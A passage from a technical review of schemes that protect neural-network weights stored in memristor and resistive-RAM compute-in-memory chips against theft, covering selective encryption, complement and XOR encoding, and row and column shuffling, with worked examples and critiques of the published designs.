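Wong and colleagues examined the danger of encrypting too little. They simulated spiking neural networks with 8-bit weights on resistive RAM, and used an evolutionary search to choose which sign bits to flip. In a network that recognises hand gestures, flipping 17 bits in a layer of 1,152 weights reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 9.1%. In the worst case, correcting five of those bits raised accuracy to 40%. Trying every set of up to five bits in that layer would take decades on one graphics card, or weeks on a thousand. Wong and colleagues recommend encrypting at least 30 weights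 in any layer, which is more than Cai and colleagues encrypted for ResNet-101.

### Decrypting one layer at a time

Cai and colleagues also schedule the decryption so that the whole network is never decrypted at once. The chip decrypts each layer just before using it and encrypts it again afterwards. It can decrypt the next layer while the current one is computing, so that only the first layer's decryption delays the result, but two layers may then be exposed together. For ResNet-101, they calculate this delay as about 1 microsecond in resistive RAM and 4 microseconds in phase-change memory, assuming one write per weight.

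Fewer cells wear out under this schedule, but they wear out as quickly as they would under full encryption, because the key is fixed and the same cells change twice in every inference. These cells also hold the weights to which the network is most sensitive. If the cells are analogue, the small shifts may do less damage than full switching. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis* suggests this for small training updates, but adds that it needs testing.

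Cai and colleagues suggest using the schedule only in devices that run infrequently, or spreading the writes over more cells. Spreading writes is harder in a crossbar than in ordinary memory, because a weight's position determines which input it multiplies. If the chip moves a row of weights, it also has to redirect that row's input.

Wong and colleagues avoid rewriting cells by leaving the encrypted bits in place and correcting each product after multiplication. The correction takes about 14.75 picojoules per encrypted bit, while rewriting a cell takes at least 1 picojoule. They report energy savings of 59 to 6,780 times over random encryption, which come from encrypting far fewer bits. XOR encoding can also be arranged so that the weights in the crossbar never need decrypting.

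### Cutting the power at the right moment

While a layer is in use, its cells hold the unencrypted weights. If the power fails at that moment, the chip cannot encrypt them again, and they stay in the crossbar. Zou and colleagues describe how an attacker could monitor a side effect such as power consumption to learn when the weights are in use, switch the chip off at that point and read the cells.

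With full encryption, one well-timed power cut can expose every weight that the chip has decrypted into its crossbars. Decrypting one layer at a time limits each cut to one layer, or two if the chip prepares the next layer early. But the attacker can restart the device and repeat the process, and because the key never changes, they can combine the weights from each cut. About a hundred successful cuts would expose all of ResNet-101. If reading the cells destroys the chip, the attacker needs a new chip for each cut. This is a real obstacle unless every unit sold contains the same network.

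Sparse encryption makes it practical to re-encrypt the weights when the power supply fails. Re-encrypting 20 weights takes about 2 microseconds at one write each, so a small capacitor might store enough energy to do it. Re-encrypting all of VGG-16 could take seconds. An assessor should check that the attacker cannot disable this circuit, and that the chip records which layers are decrypted. Without that record, the chip could apply the same shift twice after a restart and damage the weights.

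### Where encryption is still the right choice

Encryption suits weights that are stored but not in use. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) treats off-chip memory and the wires leading to it as untrusted, and protects them with authenticated encryption, which also detects changes to the data. OmniGuard, described in RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard, a two-level security framework*, uses an AES engine for off-chip weights.

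An owner may need off-chip storage because the network is too large for the chip. VGG-16, for example, has more than twice as many weights as TetraMem's MLX300 can hold. A chip that loads such a network in parts has to rewrite its crossbars anyway, so decrypting the weights as they are loaded adds no writes. Loading still wears the memristors, and the last weights loaded stay exposed in the crossbars unless the chip erases them or stores them in a protected form. The same method suits a software update, which the chip decrypts and installs once.

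Encrypted storage can also be on the chip if a separate circuit does the computing. In *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss*, Ovy, Duan and colleagues (2025) store each encrypted bit in one ferroelectric transistor, which retains a bit as a change in the voltage needed to switch it on. The key sets the direction of the read current, and the decrypted bit appears at the output without any change to the cell. They recovered every bit correctly from an 8 × 6 array on a 28-nanometre process. For a 128 × 128 array, they calculated that decryption would be about 14 times as fast as with AES. Ferroelectric transistors typically survive only about 100,000 writes, according to the *Roadmap*, but this decryption requires only reads.

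Decrypting the weights inside a memristor crossbar for each use makes sense only if the device runs rarely and an attacker is unlikely to be able to time a power cut. Cai and colleagues give the example of face recognition on a phone. At 100 uses a day, the crossbar's cells would take almost 14 years to reach 500,000 cycles.

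## Second option: encode the stored values

Decrypting weights inside a crossbar wears out its cells and exposes the plain weights while they are in use. Secure weight mapping avoids both problems. The owner writes the weights once, in an encoded form that the crossbar can multiply with directly, and the chip uses the key to correct each result. Cutting the power during use gives an attacker no advantage, because the cells hold the same encoded values whether the chip is on or off.

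Zou and colleagues invert the values in some of the columns, so that the highest becomes the lowest and vice versa. The key identifies the inverted columns. They assume an attacker who knows the network's structure and can read every conductance, but not the key, which the chip keeps in tamper-proof memory.

### Complement encoding with offset mapping

Complement encoding replaces a stored p-bit value s with 2^p − 1 − s, which flips every bit. For 4-bit values this is 15 − s, so 3 (0011) becomes 12 (1100). The encoded values still lie between 0 and 15, so the encoding doesn't require extra cell levels or a wider ADC range.

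Suppose a column of plain values s_ij would give the total y_j = Σ_i s_ij x_i. The encoded column gives

ŷ_j = Σ_i (2^p − 1 − s_ij) x_i = (2^p − 1) Σ_i x_i − y_j

and rearranging this recovers the plain total:

y_j = (2^p − 1) Σ_i x_i − ŷ_j

The chip therefore needs only the encoded column's total and the sum of the inputs. Offset mapping already supplies that sum from the spare column of 1s, so the scheme adds no memristors.

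The column from the earlier examples stores 3, 12 and 7. After encoding, it stores 12, 3 and 8.

| Row | Signed weight | Plain stored value | Encoded value (15 − plain) | Input | Encoded value × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 51 |

The inputs add up to 6, and 15 × 6 = 90. Subtracting the raw result of 51 from 90 gives 39, the same total as the plain column. The chip then removes the offset of 48 as usual and gets −9. A thief who mistakes the encoded column for a plain one subtracts 48 from 51 and gets 3.

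### Complement encoding with differential mapping

Differential mapping stores each weight as a pair of conductances, and here Zou and colleagues encode both members of the pair. If each cell holds b bits, a conductance c becomes 2^b − 1 − c. The constants cancel when the chip takes the difference:

ŷ_j = Σ_i [(2^b − 1 − c⁺_ij) − (2^b − 1 − c⁻_ij)] x_i = −Σ_i (c⁺_ij − c⁻_ij) x_i = −y_j

To get the correct result, y_j = −ŷ_j, the chip only has to reverse the sign.

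With 3-bit cells, the same three weights are stored as 0, 4 and 0 on the positive side and 5, 0 and 1 on the negative side. Encoding changes these values to 7, 3 and 7 on the positive side and 2, 7 and 6 on the negative side. Inputs of 2, 1 and 3 then give 38 on the positive side and 29 on the negative side. The difference is 9, and reversing its sign gives −9.

However, the encoded pairs are easy to recognise, which Zou and colleagues do not discuss. In their example, as in this one, one cell of every plain pair holds 0. After encoding, one cell of every pair holds the maximum, which is 7 here. Anyone who reads the cells can therefore tell an encoded column from a plain one without guessing the key. The problem remains with the 1-bit cells that Zou and colleagues simulated if the designer fills the pairs in this way, because a pair of two 0s appears only in plain columns and a pair of two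 1s only in encoded ones.

A designer can avoid this by swapping the two cells of each pair instead of complementing them. The pair 0 and 5 becomes 5 and 0, which also changes −5 to 5, so the same decoder works. The swapped column looks like an ordinary column whose weights have the opposite signs. Swapping also keeps the currents low. The six conductances in the example add up to 10 units when plain or swapped, but to 32 when complemented.

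### A decoder beside each ADC

Zou and colleagues connect a small decoder to each ADC. For offset mapping, the decoder contains a subtractor and a two-way switch. The key bit sets the switch to pass on either the ADC's output or the subtractor's. For differential mapping, the decoder uses a sign inverter in place of the subtractor. Columns share ADCs, so a crossbar with 16 ADCs needs only 16 decoders, which add less than 0.12% to the area of the simulated systems.

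If the chip splits its weights over several crossbars, a decoder for each crossbar corrects that crossbar's partial result before the chip combines the results. In the earlier example with two bits per cell, one crossbar stored 0, 3 and 1 and the other 3, 0 and 3. Encoding replaces each half h with 3 − h, so the first crossbar stores 3, 0 and 2 and the second stores 0, 3 and 0. For inputs of 2, 1 and 3, the crossbars return 12 and 3.

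The decoders now need three times the sum of the inputs, or 18. Shifting 6 left by two bits gives 24, and subtracting 6 leaves 18, so no multiplier is needed. The corrected partial results are 18 − 12 = 6 and 18 − 3 = 15, the same as the plain crossbars would return, and they combine to give 4 × 6 + 15 = 39. A single key bit serves both crossbars because they hold parts of the same weights. The chip calculates the tripled sum once for each set of inputs, in one clock cycle, and can do other work in the meantime.

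In their review, Zou and colleagues add that the scheme suits analogue memristors as well as digital ones. It needs no retraining, because the owner chooses a key and encodes the finished network's weights on an ordinary computer before loading them.

The decoder outputs the correct total, so an attacker who can probe its input and output on a running chip can see whether it changed the number, and so learn the key bit. Complement encoding therefore protects against someone who reads the cells, but not against someone who can reach the digital wiring behind the ADCs, where Huang and colleagues expected a micro-probing attacker to start.

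### More key bits from blocks and padding

With one key bit per column, a crossbar of N columns has 2^N possible keys. Under offset mapping it has 2^(N−1), because the spare column of 1s must stay unencoded. To allow more keys, Zou and colleagues divide the crossbar's M rows into k = M/x blocks of x rows and give each column a separate key bit in every block. The block size x must be a multiple of the number of rows the chip activates at once. Otherwise a single ADC reading could mix encoded and unencoded cells, and the decoder could not correct it.

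For example, suppose the first two rows of the column form one block, which stays plain, and the third row forms another, which the owner encodes. The first block gives 3 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 18, which the decoder passes on unchanged. The second gives 8 × 3 = 24. The decoder uses the sum of only the second block's inputs, 3, to calculate 15 × 3 − 24 = 21. The total is again 18 + 21 = 39.

The number of possible keys rises to 2^(k(N−1)) for offset mapping and 2^(kN) for differential mapping. For 128 × 128 cells and blocks of eight rows, Zou and colleagues state that an attacker would need 2^1016 or 2^1024 trials. But with k = 128/8 = 16 blocks, their formulas give 2^(16 × 127) = 2^2032 and 2^(16 × 128) = 2^2048. The published figures come from multiplying by the block size, 8, instead of the number of blocks. The error makes no practical difference, since nobody could try even 2^1016 keys.

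Smaller layers have fewer keys. A 32 × 32 matrix with the same block size has four blocks and 32 columns, so it has 2^128 keys. AES-128 has the same number, which is too many to try them all, though the paper treats this as limited security.

But the number of keys is a weaker measure of security here than it is for AES. One wrong bit in an AES key makes the decrypted data useless, whereas one wrong bit in a complement key gives one block of one column the wrong sign and leaves every other weight correct. An attacker may therefore be able to work out the bits separately, or make do with most of them, and a large key doesn't rule out either.

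Zou and colleagues protect small matrices by padding them with fake weights until they fill the crossbar. They draw the fake values at random from the range of the real weights and scatter the fake rows and columns among the real ones, which stay in their original order. Marking which rows and columns are real adds M + N bits to the key. For a 32 × 32 matrix in a 128 × 128 crossbar, there are about 2^100 ways to place the real rows and as many to place the real columns. Padding also hides the matrix's size, and thus a little of the network's structure, but only for layers smaller than the crossbar. The example uses 16 times as many cells as the layer needs.

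### Accuracy with random keys

Zou and colleagues adapted three image classifiers, LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-16, to CIFAR-10 and tested both versions of the encoding on them in simulation. The simulated chip stored the classifiers' 8-bit weights on 1-bit cells, in blocks of 32 rows. This takes one key bit for every 32 weights, or about 2,000 key bits for each full set of eight crossbars.

To imitate a thief, the researchers ran each encoded network with random keys and averaged the results over 40 runs. With the correct key, LeNet classified 70.27% of the images correctly, AlexNet 87.01% and VGG-16 93.09%. With all the layers encoded and random keys, the accuracy of all three fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

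This loss is surprising because a random key is right about half the time. The thief's copy therefore has the correct signs in about half of its blocks and nearly correct magnitudes everywhere, yet it is useless. A neuron adds up contributions from many blocks, and if half of them have the wrong sign, the sum bears little relation to the correct one. The result agrees with Wong and colleagues' experiments on spiking networks, where flipping a handful of sign bits ruined a layer.

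They also encoded one layer at a time, testing each of the five layers in LeNet, eight in AlexNet and 14 in VGG-16. They report that complement encoding remained effective for every layer, though they present the results in a bar chart without exact figures. An earlier scheme that hides how rows connect left some layers poorly protected, including LeNet's fourth. In the large layers of VGG-16, complement encoding also outperformed a scheme that hides how columns connect. Encoding a single layer may be enough to spoil an unaltered copy, but it leaves the thief with only one layer to repair.

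The experiment shows that a thief can't use the network by picking a key at random. It doesn't measure how accurate the network is when 80% or 90% of the key is right, because random keys of this length almost never come that close. The published averages also don't show the best result among the 40 runs. Zou and colleagues argue that nobody can find the key one column at a time, because accuracy stays near 10% while most of the network is still encoded. That argument needs a separate test against an attacker who looks at more than final accuracy.

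### What remains readable

Although the encoding affects accuracy, it hides very little about the weights. It turns a signed weight v into −v under differential mapping, and does almost the same under offset mapping. With an offset of 8, a 4-bit weight v is stored as v + 8, which the encoding changes to 15 − (v + 8) = 7 − v. A thief who subtracts the usual offset of 8 gets −1 − v. The result is the same for any number of bits if the offset is half the range.

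Someone who reads 12, 3 and 8 from the example column therefore has two candidate sets of weights. They are 4, −5 and 0 if the column is plain, or −5, 4 and −1 if it is encoded. Each weight's magnitude differs by at most 1 between the two sets, which matters in a 4-bit network but hardly at all in an 8-bit one, where weights run from −128 to 127.

The thief also knows how the signs within a block relate to one another, because all its weights flip together or not at all. A block of 32 weights at 8 bits each contains 256 bits, and the encoding hides one bit. In a convolutional layer, a filter that detects light-to-dark edges would look like one that detects dark-to-light edges if read with the wrong sign. The thief still learns that the filter detects edges, and at what angle. They can also see which weights are close to zero, and so which connections hardly matter.

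Whether this is acceptable depends on what the owner wants to protect. Hiding the signs may be enough to stop a counterfeiter from copying one chip's cells into another and selling it, as long as the key stays secret. Hiding only the signs is a poor choice for an owner who wants to keep the network's workings confidential, as a military user might. A thief who is willing to retrain the network also starts with nearly correct magnitudes for every weight.

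Smaller blocks hide more, but a block can't have fewer rows than the chip activates at once. In the simulation that number is 16, so each key bit would cover 16 weights instead of 32. Even with a separate bit for every weight, complement encoding would hide only the signs.

### XOR encoding in Secure-RRAM

XOR encoding also flips stored bits, but the chip undoes it at the crossbar's inputs instead of its outputs. Li, Huang and colleagues presented the method for resistive RAM in 2021 as part of Secure-RRAM, an in-memory computing circuit on a 40-nanometre process. It stores each bit w of a weight as e = w ⊕ k, where k is a key bit and ⊕ stands for XOR. It also stores the opposite bit, e′, in a second cell of the same column. The review by Zou and colleagues gives the identity that makes this work for an input x:

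x·w = (x·k)·e′ + (x·k′)·e

Here k′ is the opposite of k. When k is 0, e equals w, so the chip sends the input to the row that holds e. When k is 1, XOR has flipped w, so e′ equals w and the chip sends the input to the row that holds e′. The other row receives no input, so it adds nothing to the column's current. The table lists every case for an input of 1.

| True bit w | Key bit k | Cell e | Cell e′ | Cell that receives the input | Result |
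|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | e | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | e′ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | e | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | e′ | 1 |

In the last row, for instance, a thief who guesses that k is 0 sends the input to cell e and gets 0 instead of 1. With the right key, each pair of cells contributes the correct product, the currents add up as usual, and the chip needs no decoder after the ADC.

UC Riverside's *Data-Centric Hardware Security* describes the arrangement as a row of true bits beside a row of dummy bits, with a key that identifies the true row for an authorised user. A thief who reads the cells sees two exactly opposite rows and has to decide which row in each pair is real.

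XOR encoding has been implemented in silicon. Yu (2023), in *Recent Progresses of RRAM Compute-in-Memory Prototype Chips*, lists input encoding for security among the features of two generations of resistive RAM chips that Yu's group taped out with the manufacturer TSMC. This is better evidence than simulation that the circuit can be built, but it doesn't show how well the key resists an attacker.

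### Why XOR encoding doubles the cells

When the key bit k is 1, the chip needs the opposite of the stored bit. A cell that holds 0 passes almost no current whatever the input, so it cannot add the required 1 to the column's total. The chip must either store the opposite bit in a second cell or calculate its contribution afterwards by subtraction. Complement encoding can use subtraction because all the rows in a reading share one key bit. XOR encoding needs the second cell because it reads neighbouring rows together even though their key bits differ.

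The encoding therefore needs twice as many memristors as offset mapping, the same number as differential mapping. The ADC doesn't need a higher resolution, because at most one row of each pair receives an input.

SRAM doesn't have this problem to the same degree. A standard six-transistor SRAM cell already holds a bit at one internal node and its opposite at another. In *IMCE*, Shao, Fu and colleagues describe an earlier SRAM design that reaches each node through its own wordline. A memristor has only one conductance. Shao and colleagues' own design uses ferroelectric transistors and has to pair two devices per bit, with two NOR gates and two inverters to steer the input for each pair of rows.

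Ovy and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all previously reported XOR schemes for use inside a memory array needed twice the area. Their single-transistor cell avoids this, but only for reading stored data. It outputs each decrypted bit as a high or low voltage, not as a current that adds up along a column. They say the method could extend to 1T1R memories, but it would still not allow a crossbar to multiply with encrypted weights in place.

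The review by Zou and colleagues also restricts XOR encoding to single-bit cells. A cell with four levels holds two bits in one conductance, so choosing its opposite cell instead flips both bits together. A chip with multi-level memristors would have to store only one bit in each cell and then double the number of cells.

### Hiding magnitudes with XOR

XOR encoding uses extra cells but can hide magnitudes, depending on how the bits of each weight are arranged. The key acts on a row's input, which every cell in the row receives, so all the weights in a row share a key bit, as Shao and colleagues point out. If the four bits of a weight sit side by side in the same row, a key bit of 1 flips all four. This is complement encoding grouped by row instead of by column, and it hides only the sign.

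Hiding a weight's magnitude requires different key bits for its individual bits. One way is to put each bit position in a separate crossbar with its own key. With the key 0110, the value 3 (0011) is stored as 5 (0101), and a thief who reads 5 can't rule out any of the 16 possible values. Ovy and colleagues mention a resistive RAM design with separate keys for the sign and the magnitude, which strengthens the protection but requires extra processing.

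Sharing a key between weights still weakens it. If the next weight in the same row is 12 (1100), the same key turns it into 10 (1010). XORing the two encoded values gives 1111, the same result as XORing the two originals, because the key cancels out. The thief learns which bits differ between the two weights without knowing either weight. Common values also remain common after encoding. Huang (2022), in *Reliability and Security of Compute-in-Memory Based Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, used frequency analysis to look for keys that several weights share in an SRAM design. An assessor should therefore ask how many weights depend on each key bit, as well as how long the key is.

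Giving each cell its own key bit would remove the sharing, but the row structure makes this slow. Ovy and colleagues note that in an earlier memory made of paired ferroelectric transistors, cells in one row can use different keys only if the chip reads the row twice, once for each value of the key bit.

### Binary networks already have the second cell

XOR encoding often requires no extra cells in a binarized neural network, whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1, because designers often already store each weight in two memristors, one with high conductance and the other with low. They send each input to one of the two rows. Flipping a weight means swapping the states of its two cells, and flipping an input means driving the other row. These designs therefore already include most of the circuitry that XOR encoding needs.

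Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures*, use a key from a PUF to flip the signs of the weights in either the rows or the columns of such a network. Flipping the inputs to the flipped rows cancels the sign change. For columns, a comparator outputs +1 if the column's total y is at least a threshold B and −1 if it is smaller. When the key bit R is 1, the chip stores the opposite weights, so the total becomes −y, and the chip then reverses the comparator's output.

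Simply replacing B with −B would fail when y and B are equal. If both are 2, the plain column outputs +1. The flipped column compares −2 with −2, also outputs +1, and the chip then reverses this to −1. Rajendran and colleagues prevent the error by storing the threshold

B* = (1 − 2R)B + 2R

which leaves B unchanged when R is 0 and gives 2 − B when R is 1. In the example the new threshold is 0. The flipped column compares −2 with 0 and outputs −1, which the chip correctly reverses to +1. They prove that this works for every input, provided that y and B are always even. Adding 2 to the threshold then changes the result only when the two are equal.

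They tested a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 96.74% accuracy. Without the key, accuracy fell to between 7.66% and 13.3%, depending on which layers they protected and how. In each test they also swapped some rows or columns, so the figures do not isolate the effect of flipping. When they flipped columns in the first layer, which has 784 inputs, each flip bit covered 784 weights.

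Rajendran and colleagues call their method a very special case of fully homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers that let a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The comparison fits how the chip computes, because it never restores the plain weights, but it doesn't mean the weights are as well hidden. Fully homomorphic ciphers rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard, whereas a thief who reads a column of the crossbar knows that it contains either the true weights or their exact opposites.

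## Third option: shuffle rows, columns or bits

Unlike encoding, shuffling keeps the weights' values and changes their places, so a thief who reads the cells gets the right numbers in the wrong order. The key records the order, and the chip uses it to send each input to the right row and put the results back in sequence. As with encoding, the owner writes the weights only once.

### Multiplying with a shuffled matrix

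A crossbar applies one voltage to a whole row and collects one current from a whole column, so the owner has to move complete rows or columns. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed swapping the positions of individual weights, but Zou and colleagues point out in their review that this doesn't work with memristor crossbars.

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *TDPP*, shuffle both rows and columns. TDPP stands for two-dimensional permutation-based protection, a permutation being a rearrangement. The tables below apply the order from their 4 × 4 example to the column used earlier (3, 12 and 7), with a fourth row and three more columns added. This is the plain matrix:

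| Row | Input | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | | 59 | 80 | 81 | 107 |

The owner stores the rows in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 and the columns in the order D, A, B, C:

| Row | Input | Column D | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
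| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 107 | 59 | 80 | 81 |

The chip rearranges the inputs from 2, 1, 3, 4 to 3, 4, 2, 1, so each row still receives its own input. The totals are 107, 59, 80 and 81, and the chip moves the first to the end. A thief who applies the inputs in their usual order gets 73, 76, 60 and 64.

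The inputs add up to 10 in any order, so the correction for offset mapping still works. Each column's total also stays the same. Complement encoding, by contrast, can turn a column of mostly low values into one of mostly high values, and *TDPP* warns that the chip may then need a more precise ADC. This matters only if the designer has fitted the ADC to the usual totals, because the largest possible total doesn't change.

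Four rows have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, written 4!. Sixteen rows have 16!, or about 2^44, and 128 rows have about 2^716. Shuffling the columns separately multiplies the count, so a 4 × 4 matrix has 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements.

### Why reordering neurons hides nothing by itself

Some of these arrangements don't make a thief's work any harder. Each column of one layer's matrix gives the output of one neuron, and that output feeds one row of the next layer's matrix. If the owner moves a neuron's column in the first matrix and its row in the second to the same new position, the network calculates exactly what it did before.

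In symbols, suppose the first layer turns an input x into h = f(xA), and the second turns h into hB. The function f acts on each neuron's total separately. Let P be a matrix that only changes the order of things, so that multiplying by P and then by its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order. Then

f(xAP) PᵀB = f(xA) PPᵀB = f(xA) B

and P has disappeared. In the example, if the owner also stores the next layer's rows in the order D, A, B, C, the two layers fit together as they stand, and a thief can run them without a key.

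The secret is how the order of one layer's outputs differs from the order of the next layer's inputs. Suppose the owner shuffles the 128 columns of one layer and the 128 rows of the next with separate keys. The thief only has to find the single order that links the two layers, which leaves 128! possibilities rather than 128! × 128!.

The same rule applies to convolutional layers, but with whole channels instead of single neurons. *MirageNet* (2026), a scheme for devices with a graphics processor, shuffles the input channels and the matching parts of each filter together, so the result doesn't change. It stores the shuffle orders in a protected area of the processor and uses them to line up the layers.

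Shuffling only the network's final outputs gives little protection. Ten classes can be ordered in 10! ways, about 3.6 million, but a thief doesn't have to search them, because running some labelled pictures shows which output responds to which class. The shuffle nevertheless cuts the measured accuracy to about 10% on average, since a random order leaves an average of one label in ten correct. The stolen copy still sorts the pictures properly but gives the classes the wrong names, so an assessor who sees a wrong-key accuracy of 10% should check whether the shuffled labels alone explain it.

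### Hiding how positive and negative rows pair up

Under differential mapping, a thief needs to know which row of the negative crossbar belongs to which row of the positive one. *Security Enhancement for RRAM Computing System through Obfuscating Crossbar Row Connections* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the owner hide this link by shuffling only the rows of the negative crossbar.

The earlier column stored 0, 4 and 0 on its positive side and 5, 0 and 1 on its negative side. If the owner stores the negative side as 0, 1 and 5, a thief who subtracts row by row gets 0, 3 and −5 instead of −5, 4 and −1. The chip sends the inputs 1, 3 and 2 to the shuffled side, which gives 0 + 3 + 10 = 13 as before.

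A keyed switching circuit between the two crossbars redirects the inputs. It uses transistor switches instead of logic gates because it carries analogue voltages. Connecting all 256 rows at once would take 256 multiplexers (selector switches) with 256 inputs each. Zou and colleagues use far fewer because their chip activates only 16 rows at a time. For each batch, 16 multiplexers each pick one row from a group of 16. Another 16 multiplexers rearrange the chosen signals, and 16 demultiplexers each send one signal to a row in the demultiplexer's group on the other side.

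With x rows active at a time and k rows in each group, this circuit can produce x! · (k!)^x orders. For 256 rows, with x and k both 16, that is (16!)^17, or about 2^752. This is far fewer than the 2^1684 possible orders of 256 rows, but still far too many to try. However, according to *TDPP*, the circuit works on a 256-row crossbar only if the chip activates exactly 16 rows at a time, because every multiplexer in the first stage has to connect to every one in the middle stage.

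Zou and colleagues simulated the scheme with 8-bit weights on 256 × 256 crossbars and tested it on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy with every layer shuffled.

| Network | With the key | Without the key, analogue cells | Without the key, 1-bit cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 65.13% | 11.82% | 9.04% |
| AlexNet | 73.57% | 9.81% | 10.32% |
| VGG-16 | 90.07% | 9.61% | 11.36% |

Layers near the input generally mattered most, because their errors spread through all the later layers. Shuffling only the two most sensitive layers kept the accuracy of every stolen network below 17%. With 1-bit cells, shuffling only the crossbars that held the top bit of the weights in those two layers kept accuracy below 15%. But these tests ran the stolen weights without modifying them. A thief could also discard or retrain the scrambled top bits, and the rest of the network would be correct.

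The cells also reveal which rows belong together, which Zou and colleagues do not discuss. If the designer fills each pair in the simplest way, one of its two cells always holds 0. A positive row and a negative row therefore cannot belong together if both hold a nonzero value in the same column. If a quarter of the 1-bit cells in each row hold a 1, two unrelated rows would have no such overlap in any of the 256 columns only about once in 15 million cases, so a thief could pair up the rows by comparing their values, without trying any keys.

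The analogue version of the scheme doesn't have this weakness. Its random number generator varies how the chip splits each weight between two cells. Zou and colleagues added this step to stop a thief who can read only one crossbar of the pair. Zero is the only value that a pair of 1-bit cells can store in two ways, as two 0s or two 1s. Choosing between these at random would weaken the clue.

### Moving blocks of columns

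In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the column connections between one crossbar and the next. According to *TDPP*, their design divides the crossbar into blocks with as many rows and columns as the chip activates at once, then shuffles the blocks along the column direction. A multiplexer and a demultiplexer steer the signals to the right blocks.

The number of possible orders depends on the block size. A 256 × 256 crossbar with blocks of 16 rows by 16 columns has 16 bands of 16 blocks, which gives (16!)^16 orders, about 2^708. With blocks of 128 by 128, there are two bands of two blocks and only 2 × 2 = 4 orders. If the chip activates the whole crossbar at once, there is nothing to shuffle. *TDPP* cites the NeuRRAM chip as evidence that this is possible, so a scheme that works with today's small blocks may fail on a later chip.

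Zou and colleagues simulated this design and the row-link design for comparison. They report that both made the stolen networks useless when every layer was protected, though they give no separate accuracy figures.

### Routing the inputs through an SRAM array

Huang and colleagues place a second array, made of SRAM cells, in front of the crossbar to reorder its inputs. This array has one column for each row of the crossbar. Each column holds a single 1 and otherwise 0s (one-hot coding), and the position of the 1 selects which of the previous layer's outputs goes to that crossbar row. For the order 3, 4, 1, 2, the first column has its 1 in the third row, the second in the fourth, and so on. Multiplying the inputs by this array changes only their order. SRAM loses its contents without power, so a thief who takes a switched-off chip finds the shuffled weights but not the order.

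Huang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on VGG-8 with CIFAR-10, where the unprotected network was about 92% accurate. Shuffling any single layer after the first with random keys reduced accuracy to below 20%. They did not shuffle the first layer because a colour picture has only three input channels, which can be ordered in only six ways. Shuffling the top two bits of each weight caused most of the accuracy loss. Each bit position has its own crossbar in this design, so a chip can shuffle some bits and not others.

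Partly correct keys are more of a problem. When 64 of 128 positions were right, the network was still too accurate for the scheme to count as secure. A random key is very unlikely to get that many right. Huang and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance of getting at least n positions right, and their formula simplifies to 1/n!, whatever the length of the key. For 64 positions, that is about 1 in 2^296. In a layer with 32 channels, half the key is only 16 positions, and the limit rises to about 1 in 2^44. These limits apply only to random keys, not to a thief who can deduce half of the order from the stored weights.

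For small layers, Huang and colleagues add fake rows. The SRAM array sends these rows an input of zero, so they don't affect the totals. A 32-channel layer has about 2^118 possible orders, and adding 16 fake rows raises this to about 2^159.

### Rearranging lines with a Benes network

For 128 rows, the SRAM array needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. A Benes network can produce the same row orders with 832 switches. Each switch has two inputs and two outputs, and one key bit controls it. The signals go straight through if the bit is 0 and cross over if it is 1.

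Designers build larger networks out of smaller ones. For four lines, the first column has two switches. Each of them sends its upper output to one middle switch and its lower output to another. The last column has two more switches, each of which takes one signal from each middle switch. To produce the order 3, 4, 1, 2:

1. Both switches in the first column send their signals straight through, so lines 1 and 3 reach the upper middle switch and lines 2 and 4 reach the lower one.
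2. Both middle switches cross their signals, which puts 3 before 1 and 4 before 2.
3. The first switch in the last column receives 3 and 4, and the second receives 1 and 2. Both pass them straight through.

An eight-line network has a first and last column of four switches each, with two four-line networks between them. Built the same way, a network for 2^b lines has 2b − 1 columns of 2^(b−1) switches. A 16-line network (b = 4) therefore has 7 columns of 8 switches, or 56 in all.

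| Lines | Switches, each with one key bit | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 16 | 56 | about 2^44 |
| 128 | 832 | about 2^716 |
| 256 | 1,920 | about 2^1684 |

A Benes network can put its lines in any order without two signals competing for the same wire. However, different keys often produce the same order. A four-line network has six switches, whose 64 settings produce only 24 orders. Since 64 settings cannot be divided evenly among 24 orders, random keys make some orders more likely than others. With 16 lines, a 56-bit key selects among only about 2^44 orders.

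### Shuffling rows and columns in TDPP

In TDPP, a Benes network rearranges each layer's inputs before they reach the crossbars and restores the order of the outputs. The network works on digital values, after the ADCs, and doesn't depend on how many rows the chip activates at once. The chip can restore the order after pooling and activation, because both treat each channel separately.

In one version of the design, the chip processes one layer at a time and uses a single Benes network and one key for all layers. In the other, the chip runs several layers in parallel, with a different key for each layer and a Benes network in each tile (a group of processing elements). If a layer is too large for one crossbar, the chip splits it and uses the same key for every part. To save key storage, the rows and columns of a layer also share a key.

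A designer can replace one large Benes network with several small ones. Sixteen 16-line networks need 896 switches instead of 1,920, but each line can then move only within its group of 16. The number of possible orders falls from about 2^1684 to 2^708.

Zou and colleagues simulated the scheme on 256 × 256 crossbars with 8-bit weights and CIFAR-10. The table shows how accurate the stolen networks were when the thief ran the weights exactly as stored.

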